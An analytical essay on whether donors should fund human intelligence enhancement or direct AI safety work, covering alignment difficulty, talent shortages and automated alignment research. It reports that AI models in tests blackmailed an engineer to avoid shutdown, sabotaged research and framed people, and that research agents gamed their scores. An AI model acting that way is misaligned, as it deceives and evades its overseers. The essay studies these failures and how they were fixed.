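# Funding human intelligence enhancement versus direct AI safety work

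## What is proposed, and what does it compete with?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several large companies are trying to build it. Some researchers and donors fear that it will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans, and they call the chance of either outcome existential risk. Their money has gone mostly to direct AI safety work, which consists of alignment research and AI governance. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend and value. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) argues that this is difficult because developers grow and shape these systems without being able to specify what they will want or verify what they will do. AI governance covers the laws, standards, treaties, advocacy and institutions that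 might keep development safe.

A few people who share the fear think alignment may be too hard for anyone now alive, so they want part of the money to go to making people intelligent enough to solve it. Intelligence enhancement means raising people's cognitive ability by biological or technical methods. Its advocates often call it "human intelligence amplification", or HIA. A donor with a fixed budget has to decide whether a million dollars does more good in a stem-cell laboratory than in an alignment group or a campaign for an AI treaty.

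Enhancement could start with embryos or adults. Germline enhancement means choosing or changing the genome of future children. In embryo selection, a clinic makes several embryos by IVF, predicts a trait from each one's genes and implants the embryo with the best prediction. Embryo editing would instead change an embryo's DNA, and the child could pass the change on. Adult enhancement could use brain gene editing or brain implants. Brain gene editing would send editing molecules into the cells of a living brain to install genetic variants associated with higher intelligence. Brain implants would read and write electrical signals through electrodes, linking brain tissue to a computer or to other brain tissue.

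Companies already sell embryo selection, but its effect on intelligence is small. Mother Jones (2026) cites a 2019 calculation that choosing among five embryos would gain parents about 2.5 IQ points on average. To help solve alignment, advocates want enhancement strong enough to make people world-class thinkers. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks readers to imagine gains of 30 or 50 IQ points. His earlier *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) set a much higher target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is nominally an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach if scores followed a bell curve.

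The same overview estimates that fully applying present genetic knowledge in germline engineering would add about 50 points, bringing the child of average parents to around 150. On the same bell curve, roughly one person in 2,300 reaches that level naturally, so the world already has a great many of them. Funding a plan that needs people at 150 is therefore very different from funding one that needs people at 205.

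### How donors compare causes

Effective altruist donors, who try to do the most good with a given sum, commonly compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how little money and labour the problem receives relative to what it could use. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of the good that one more dollar does. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (2025), an appeal for the organisation that Benson-Tilsen founded, uses these criteria. It ranks germline enhancement among the top few priorities for reducing existential risk from AI and calls deliberate work on speeding it up very neglected. It is more tentative about tractability, pointing to the amount of technical and social work waiting for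 someone to do it.

The two options should be compared by the effect of the marginal dollar, meaning the next one given. This can differ greatly from the average effect of the dollars already spent, since early donors tend to take the best projects. Suppose (the figures are made up) that direct AI safety work receives $200 million a year and enhancement $4 million. Another $1 million enlarges the first budget by 0.5 per cent and the second by 25 per cent. If each extra 1 per cent of direct work lowers existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, the extra million lowers it by 0.005 points. Enhancement matches that if each extra 1 per cent of its budget lowers the risk by 0.0002 points, a fiftieth as much, because its budget is a fiftieth of the size. But however neglected enhancement is, funding it won't lower the risk if the technology arrives after AGI has already determined the outcome.

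### Six premises

The argument for moving money to enhancement needs all of the following to be true, at least to some degree:

1. Alignment is too hard for today's researchers in the time they have.
2. More cognitive ability would help.
3. Strong enhancement is feasible.
4. It can arrive in time, either because dangerous AGI is further off than many people think or because a pause (an enforced halt or long slowdown of AI development) holds AGI back.
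5. Money speeds it up.
6. Few others will pay.

The following sections test each premise in turn. If a donor gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that they all hold is about 12 per cent. Enhancement may still be worth funding, because a 12 per cent chance of a large reduction in risk can be worth more than a near-certain but tiny reduction. Direct work depends on premises too. Someone who funds alignment research is betting that present-day people, perhaps with AI help, can solve the problem soon enough and that the next grant brings the solution closer.

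The first premise also gives enhancement only limited support. Believing that alignment is hopelessly hard is a reason to stop funding alignment research, but not governance. If anything, it makes a treaty that halts AGI development look more urgent. For pessimists about alignment, the relevant comparison is therefore between enhancement and a pause campaign.

### Two versions of the case

Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations doing alignment research. According to Mother Jones, he left convinced that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos. He puts the odds that AGI turns on humanity by 2050 at around 20 per cent. Many people in his circle are more pessimistic, and his estimate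 leaves time for children to grow up.

His appeal to effective altruists, *New cause area* (2026), calls a pause the top priority. But he says a pause only provides more time, and humanity will still need some way out of the danger in the long run, so work on enhancement should continue alongside the campaign for a pause. Writing about *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), which funds enhancement and on which he advises, he said that extra brainpower would give people a relatively better chance at alignment, "though maybe not a high chance".

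Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue for enhancement in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Why would making humans smarter help?* they say that alignment looks solvable in principle, but that people aren't good enough at judging their own ideas for a researcher's belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were learning to make gold and could not tell that feeling from real knowledge. In most sciences this mistake does little harm, because the scientist can learn from it and try again, but a mistake with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave nobody to try again.

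Proponents want people who are a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, and who would notice when they were rationalising and expect an idea to work only when it was going to. They cite Einstein as evidence that a mind can find the right answer from thin data, as he did with general relativity. But Einstein also spent his last three decades on a unified field theory that never worked, which casts some doubt on the claim that ability at this level brings sound judgement about one's own theories.

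Yudkowsky and Soares argue against building a smarter machine to solve alignment, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They say enhanced humans would come "pre-aligned", with much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and that other people could mostly understand them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a small group of geniuses might grab power. To guard against that, they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in an institution with well-designed incentives.

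They call enhancement a highly leveraged option that deserves much more investment than it gets, and the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown of frontier AI, though they are very uncertain whether the plan would work. They rule out using enhancement to win the race. They think the work would take large numbers of enhanced researchers years or decades, and that the plan cannot run alongside AI development at all.

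The idea predates the book. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quoted an earlier MIRI footnote saying that both men thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, and should first enhance people, "e.g., via uploading" (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). Benson-Tilsen is wary of that route because a partly successful brain emulation could itself be a major step towards AGI.

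The two versions imply different budgets. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a shutdown has to come first, and a donor who thinks a shutdown has a one in ten chance of happening should value enhancement at about a tenth of what it would be worth after one. Enhancement then complements governance spending, because it gives people a way to use the time a shutdown provides. If Benson-Tilsen is right that AGI may be decades away in any case, laboratory work has some value even if the campaign for a pause fails.

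The two versions are not independent testimony, though, because the first reason Benson-Tilsen gives for his view in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) is partly that Yudkowsky says so.

### Routes that do not run through alignment

Enhanced people might lower the risk without solving alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the book's supplement, describes two ways. First, designing treaties, policies, professional rules and social norms is difficult intellectual work that smarter people would be more likely to do well. Second, if many very able people sped up science and medicine, there would be less justification for rushing to build superhuman AI, since humanity could get much of the benefit without it.

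In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen develops the governance route further. A richer and less hard-pressed society has spare capacity to watch over AI research and negotiate treaties. Most people, he says, do not want anyone to build AGI. If enhancement reached everybody, the majority would get better at restraining the few who build it anyway. (If only a small group had access, he expects that this could go the other way.)

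He also gives the best answer to this. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists what slows the regulation of AI: the legwork of explaining the danger, the time politicians need to take it in, their other preoccupations, and lobbying by people who profit from AI. New ideas would do little about most of these. Politicians would not be enhanced either, since the technology would do little for most people already alive. AGI research does depend on new ideas, so enhancement could help it more than it helps regulators, and so let it escape their control. This seems right for any law that a campaigner hopes to pass in the next ten or twenty years, and a donor who wants such a law should pay for lawyers and organisers. Enhancement looks more useful for governance over a longer period, because nobody knows how to keep a worldwide ban in force for a century, and working that out may well take new ideas.

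The second route rests on people's reasons for wanting AGI, such as cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap energy. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of geniuses were already supplying these, gambling on AGI would lose its appeal and its public justification. But AI companies also want profit and a lead over their rivals, and they expect AGI to be software they can copy at will and run day and night, which no number of gifted humans can match. A child enhanced before birth would also need decades to produce any cures, while the companies promise theirs soon. Enhancement could even speed up AGI development. Benson-Tilsen's own list of dangers includes AI developers hurrying for fear that enhanced people will replace or stop them, and governments hurrying because a rival state is keeping enhancement to itself. This deserves the least weight of all the claimed benefits.

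Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger, and that their colleagues would find it hard to dismiss warnings from people clearly smarter than themselves. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* objected that intelligence does not bring strategic judgement with it, since several million people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are doing anything about existential risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen answered that such judgement takes high ability together with other traits that nobody has identified, so people who have those traits would achieve more with a higher IQ. That may be true, but if the other traits turn up only by chance, a programme would have to enhance a great many people to get a few who have the full combination.

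### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen has a shorter argument that doesn't rely on these mechanisms. He says that making humanity less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one. He concludes that raising it would probably reduce the risk, but admits that this is not really a proof.

The argument comes from *The Reversal Test* (2006), in which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord set out to expose status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, though half would be expected to swap. When people think that changing some quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall, Bostrom and Ord's test is to ask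 whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. People who say yes are claiming that the quantity is at a local optimum, a point from which a small step either way makes things worse. Few points on a curve are local optima, so it is up to them to explain why this one is.

Bostrom and Ord consider four arguments that an opponent of enhancement might offer. The first is that evolution may already have set human intelligence at the best level. They reply that evolution selected for reproduction, when food was scarce and a larger brain needed more of it. Second, adjusting to the change may be difficult, but people would have to adjust only once and the benefit would last. Third, enhancement may be risky, but unforeseen gains are as possible as unforeseen losses, and smarter people could also protect themselves against other dangers. Finally, morality may concern only people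 who already exist or will exist whatever we decide, but even then, people alive today could gain from a more capable younger generation.

They also offer a thought experiment in which a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a safe gene therapy would exactly offset it. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison begins to clear, and everyone will become cleverer than they were before it arrived. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back, yet leaving it out has the same result as if people had simply enhanced themselves.

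This is a good argument against reflexive opposition, but a much weaker one about AI risk, because some people can answer yes to Benson-Tilsen's first question. Someone who thinks that AGI arrives once enough brilliant people have worked on it may believe that a slightly less intelligent humanity would be safer, at least for this century. That wish is odd but consistent, and someone who wants less intelligence than we have now isn't showing status quo bias. Steve Clarke raises more general doubts in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), arguing that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way of meeting the burden of proof and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

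Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the reversal test is also less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. It works best for gains of a few points, which donors can already buy without new biotechnology. A commenter on *New cause area* pointed to the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works against lead poisoning, and put its cost at less than a dollar per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be a fantastic intervention if the figure was right, but said that humanity especially needs more people who are very, very smart. Removing lead will not produce such people, and the large change needed to do so is where the reversal test is least conclusive.

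## Is raw cognitive ability what holds alignment research back?

The binding constraint on a kind of work is the input that would raise output most if there were more of it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an alignment project needs one experienced leader and four junior researchers. A field with 50 leaders and 400 juniors can run 50 projects, and half the juniors have nothing to do. Ten more leaders would allow ten more projects, while another hundred juniors would allow none. In real research, a strong junior can do part of a leader's job, but the effect of a grant still depends heavily on whether it adds the input that is in short supply.

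Enhancement would relieve a shortage of exceptional ability. Several other things could be scarcer:

- research judgement, which means knowing which questions are worth asking and which results to believe (people in the field often call it "research taste");
- experienced managers who can supervise newcomers;
- computing power for training and testing models;
- access to frontier models, the most capable ones, which companies mostly keep to themselves;
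- feedback from experiments, meaning how quickly and reliably a test exposes a bad idea;
- time before AGI arrives;
- political will, which could buy time through a pause.

Donors can buy computing power within months, but researchers take years to develop judgement, and each AI company decides who gets access to its models. The scarcest input may also be different for making today's AI systems behave than for aligning a superintelligence, and much of the disagreement about enhancement comes from people thinking of different problems.

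### The argument that ability is scarce

Benson-Tilsen thinks that alignment is held back by a lack of insightful, creative and careful thought, and that more money or equipment won't produce it. Minds are among the most complex things there are, and he argues that people would have to understand values, creativity and self-modification far better than anyone does now to make a superhuman mind aim reliably at a particular outcome. He compares the task to the ancient Greeks having only 15 years to reach the moon.

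The comparison is at least as good an argument that alignment research lacks time rather than intelligence. As far as anyone knows, the Greeks were no less intelligent than the engineers who eventually got to the moon. They lacked two thousand years of mathematics, chemistry and metallurgy, which people of ordinary ability later accumulated. If alignment is like that, a long pause would do more than a cleverer generation. Someone who thinks a long pause is impossible could still want the cleverer generation, in the hope that it would make the same progress faster.

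Yudkowsky and Soares worry more specifically that researchers can't tell a working solution from one that only looks plausible. Another example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a shortage of researchers. Suppose that for every proposal that would align a superintelligence, people come up with 50 that look just as good but would fail. Anyone who picks one has about a 2 per cent chance of picking one that works. Doubling the number of researchers would double both kinds of proposal, so the chance would stay the same. But if researchers could judge proposals well enough to reject 95 per cent of the failures, only two or three would remain for each real solution, and the chance would rise to about 29 per cent.

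An experiment that exposed 95 per cent of the failures would raise the chance by just as much, without anyone becoming more intelligent. So the dispute is largely about whether tests on AI systems too weak to be dangerous can expose the flaws that would matter in a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think humanity can rely on experience to correct its mistakes here. The online dialogue *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that unenhanced researchers with a hundred years would settle on a solution that sounded plausible but didn't work, and that everyone would then die. If he is right, a pause won't save anyone unless people also get better at judging proposed solutions, through enhancement or some other means.

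### The argument for experiment and engineering

How much exceptional ability matters depends on how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) uses a graph by Chris Olah, his colleague at Anthropic, that shows how difficult AI safety might be on a scale from trivial to impossible. Between those ends, in order of difficulty, are the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem (one of the deepest in theoretical computer science). Engineers built working steam engines about a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Apollo needed enormous sums of money and good organisation, but not people more intelligent than any before them. A shortage of genius looks like the main obstacle only towards the P versus NP end of the scale. Hubinger thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he is still very worried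 about future ones.

Researchers who expect alignment to be like developing the steam engine want to build things, test them and fix what breaks. They also have reason to think that good but unexceptional people can contribute, because a young field has many easy discoveries left. Former physicists in alignment like to recall Paul Dirac's remark that second-rate physicists could do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics.

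Two of the best-known alignment teams have recently moved towards this way of working. Both study interpretability, or what happens inside an AI model. Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems it could attack directly, using experiments to measure its progress. Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, but Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now puts more of its effort into research likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

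Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, though a pessimist could say that both teams are retreating from the part of the problem that is too hard for them. Claude models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and somebody has to find out why. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. These are signs that the field is short of time, but they are little evidence of whether its researchers are clever enough.

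### A failure that researchers managed to fix

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models, acting as autonomous agents, into fictional dilemmas. Models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how researchers tried to find the cause of this alignment failure and fix it.

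They considered three explanations for the behaviour: Anthropic's training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have led to it indirectly, or the safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, so a model working on its own with software tools fell back on what it had absorbed from its initial training text, which includes a good deal of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

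The team first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a very similar temptation. Average misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The team then had a model write new examples under extra instructions that made it reason about its ethics, and removed those instructions before training on the examples. Misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

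Next they tried quite different examples, in which a human user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these (a token is a word or a piece of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the direct examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Claude drafted these conversations, then rewrote its own answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When the researchers skipped the final rewrite, misbehaviour went back up to 19 per cent.

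None of this work required someone of von Neumann's ability. The researchers formed a guess, tried it, compared many variants and kept what worked, and they count quick trials of different datasets among the most important parts of the project. They did need access to retrain a leading company's models, which few outsiders have. They also needed the judgement to aim for more than a good score. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test did little for the model's behaviour elsewhere, so a team that trained this way until the blackmail disappeared would have had a perfect score, a model still misaligned in other ways and a test that could no longer detect the problem.

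It is uncertain how far results like this generalize. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories of AIs behaving well, which cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In their experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can lead two models to adopt different values even when the rest of their alignment training is identical. But OpenAI researchers reported a negative result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, after trying documents about aligned and misaligned AIs on their own model. The effects tended to vanish after the model had learned to reason, and on realistic tests it made little difference which kind of document the model had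 read. The companies used different models and documents, which may fully explain the different results, but nobody could have predicted those results.

Engels and Nanda ran into a similar puzzle at Google DeepMind (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, 2026). AI companies often train a new model on answers written by an older one. Deleting the answers that show a bad habit works surprisingly badly at stopping the new model from picking it up. In one case, having a different model answer a small set of prompts removed a tendency to blackmail, but deleting those prompts did not. Engels and Nanda discuss seven possible explanations and still don't know which features of the data pass the habit on.

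In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't refute the earlier work. Kutasov and colleagues admitted they couldn't fully explain why their methods worked and called the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem.

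These results suggest that researchers today can often fix a failure they can see, but can't yet predict how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested. Aligning a superintelligence would require such predictions, so the results give Yudkowsky and Soares some support. Alignment research does look a bit like alchemy, with recipes that work for reasons nobody knows. It is much less clear whether the missing theory needs better minds or just another ten years of experiments, since chemistry also began with recipes and people of ordinary human ability turned it into a science.

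Enhanced people would add least where good tests already exist. For alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) identifies human researcher time as the bottleneck, and the AI agents in the study found better methods than 28 experienced researchers did. Enhancement has to justify its cost on problems where no test can determine who is right.

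### What safety organisations say they are short of

Employers are another source of evidence, since they know which vacancies they can't fill. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, has surveyed employers twice. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. The interviewers sorted researchers into "Connectors", who find new ways of thinking about the problem, "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from them, and "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects.

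Safety teams at the big AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators because they had a backlog of experiments. Growing organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted Amplifiers. Connectors most resemble the geniuses that enhancement is supposed to produce, but few organisations showed much interest in hiring one. Most small groups already had a founder with a big idea and wanted people to test it. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" person would be useful, said the ideas would have to be really good, because the field already had plenty of people whose big ideas were not good enough.

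By the end of 2025, demand had shifted towards senior people able to supervise others. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that this was the main shortage in technical organisations. Money alone doesn't solve it, since each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision and turn away promising beginners. The interviewees considered research taste perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. In governance, the biggest shortage was of people who combined a grasp of policy with direct experience of government, which people mostly acquire by working there.

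One finding from the later interviews is more favourable to enhancement. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine work of running experiments, though they were still mostly hiring Iterators at the time.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of documents on hiring, also finds plenty of young technical researchers and too few senior ones to guide them. It probably draws on some of the same interviews, so it adds little independent evidence. MATS Research describes its own findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. MATS is also a training programme that relies on donations, so it has something to gain from a finding that the field needs more training.

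A bigger problem is that employers can only report a shortage of people they can imagine hiring, and they don't advertise posts for people far smarter than Einstein. An organisation built around one research programme will also ask for people to carry it out, even if the programme is a dead end. A commenter on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, the version of the 2024 survey posted on the forum LessWrong, complained that its definition of technical work favoured theories with a strong basis in experiment and left out much of mathematics and philosophy. Someone like Benson-Tilsen would expect the answer to come from those omitted areas.

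These interviews are good evidence about what would help existing organisations next year, but poor evidence about what would solve alignment. A donor who wants to help those organisations soon should probably fund longer fellowships and senior researchers' time, because that could ease the shortage of mentors within a few years. Enhancement wouldn't ease it at all in that time. Enhanced people would also start as beginners, and unless they learned research judgement largely on their own, they would compete with everyone else for the same few mentors.

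### Does measured ability predict scientific achievement?

This leaves open whether more ability makes for better science among people who already have a lot of it. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) say that greater ability leads to greater achievement with no threshold, though important achievements also require other things. They reject the popular view that beyond some point, often put at an IQ of about 120, extra intelligence stops mattering and character and luck decide the rest, and they blame that view on badly designed research.

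Their evidence comes mainly from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which they direct. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes SMPY as a planned 50-year study that began in 1971 and follows more than 5,000 people in five cohorts. Talent searches found four of the cohorts by giving seventh-graders, aged about 12 or 13, an American exam designed for students several years older, the SAT. The fifth consists of graduate students in science and engineering. The searches used a harder exam because ordinary school tests are too easy to separate very able children from one another. The top 1 per cent begins at an IQ of roughly 135, and a test on which everybody above that level gets full marks can't show whether the differences among them matter.

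The differences matter quite a lot. In *Top 1 in 10,000* (2001), Lubinski and colleagues reported on 320 people who had scored at that level before age 13. Ten years later, they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the rate of the general population. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent for more than 25 years. Among people with the same highest degree, those with higher maths scores in early adolescence were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This makes it harder to argue that high scorers do better only because universities admit them to doctoral programmes.

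Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01 per cent on an exam before they were 13 with 586 graduate students from leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties the two groups had been about equally successful, for instance at winning tenure-track jobs at top universities. The exam was remarkably good at identifying such people, about as good as a leading department a decade later. But the departments had chosen students who were already committed to science and good at it, without requiring a score that only one child in 10,000 gets.

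How much this helps the case for enhancement depends on how strong the enhancement is. If the talent-search scores measured general intelligence, the top 0.01 per cent would begin at an IQ of about 156. That is slightly above the IQ of around 150 that Benson-Tilsen expects germline engineering to give the child of average parents. SMPY therefore has evidence on people of roughly that ability, and they are far more likely than others to become productive scientists. Nobody has such evidence for an IQ of 205, because there is hardly anyone at that level to study. Studies of living people therefore can't show whether output would keep rising with ability or flatten out.

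SMPY also can't show that raising a child's ability would raise their achievements by as much as its comparisons suggest, because high scores weren't assigned at random. Children who enter a talent search probably have attentive parents and teachers, and high scorers may differ from other children in ambition and interests as well as ability. Genetic variants that raise test scores would bring only some of those advantages. I expect enhancement to have a real benefit, but a smaller one than the gap between SMPY's high and low scorers suggests.

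The outcomes SMPY measured are also a problem. Doctorates, patents, publications and university posts show that someone has become a working scientist, as thousands of people do every year, most of them in fields where a wrong idea eventually fails a test. Yudkowsky and Soares need people who can tell that an idea is wrong before any test is possible, and SMPY didn't measure that ability.

IQ may be a poor guide to that kind of judgement. Most of the people yams and colleagues interviewed in 2024 thought measures of general intelligence were not enough to identify a promising Connector, though a few thought they were. The majority most trusted having several experts talk with the candidate at length, usually over weeks. Benson-Tilsen himself expects wisdom, philosophical insight and creativity to be harder to enhance than intelligence. A small programme could therefore easily produce a few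 more brilliant people with big ideas that don't work, and employers say they already have enough such people.

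## Will AI systems supply the missing research ability first?

AI companies expect AI itself to supply the extra research ability. They plan to give AI systems more of the alignment research as the systems improve, and to use each generation to help align the next. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision and can also do alignment research. If that works, a company could run thousands of automated alignment researchers long before an enhanced child finished school, and enhanced people would not be needed for this purpose.

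Donors can also fund this plan. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that automation might make it possible to solve alignment in time by devoting enough computing power to it. They acknowledge that companies will build the most profitable tools anyway, so a donor may bring some of them forward by only weeks or months. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months could determine whether a safety technique arrives before the danger it addresses. They suggest funding collections of good research to train models on, ways of grading such work, and software that helps existing models do it. They think about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already have been focusing on AI tools in this broad category, which also includes forecasting and negotiation aids.

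### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

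In December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem by one of its internal Claude models. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved way of moving the points of such a space) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. Antipov reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) that the argument takes five pages.

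If alignment mainly lacked people who could prove very hard theorems, AI would already be supplying the missing ability. AI is less impressive at ordinary research work but is improving fast. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents were much better at watching training runs for problems (79 per cent) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25 per cent). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. Outside testers also find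 that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Agents have also done some alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people trying to supervise an AI smarter than they are. A training method scored 0 per cent if the strong model only matched its teacher and 100 per cent if it reached its best possible performance. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 97 per cent.

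The best method also did well on maths problems that were not used to develop it, and moderately well on coding. But it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student model to give that answer every time.

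In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe the comparison between AI agents and 28 experienced researchers. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents could test and revise theirs for up to 48 hours. The agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours on average, so part of their advantage came from being allowed to iterate. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The monitors caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

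Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. Agents like these could ease that shortage soon. But in both experiments, people had already chosen the problem and built a way to score success, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging".

### Who checks the answer?

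Mathematicians can trust a proof they don't understand by writing it in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. In November 2026 Anthropic released a 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs accept the proof, although no human has read it.

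Even when a computer has checked a proof, somebody has to make sure that it checked the right statement. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore ran Claude's proof through three checkers and also confirmed that its formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, since mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces. For alignment, nobody yet knows how to express a statement such as "This system will never turn on people" in Lean.

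The fullest version of this objection is in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They say research tasks range from crisp ones, where experts can reliably agree whether an answer is right, to fuzzy ones, where they can't. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks because researchers can't put a possibly dangerous AI in charge of something important and wait to see whether it causes a disaster. They have to run safer tests and judge what the results imply.

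They then have to combine the results into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be dangerous, and they could go badly wrong here too. If five tests each have a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance that all five will pass it is one in 100,000 when their blind spots are unrelated, but one in ten when they share the same blind spot. Automated research makes shared blind spots more likely, since the agents may all be copies of one model.

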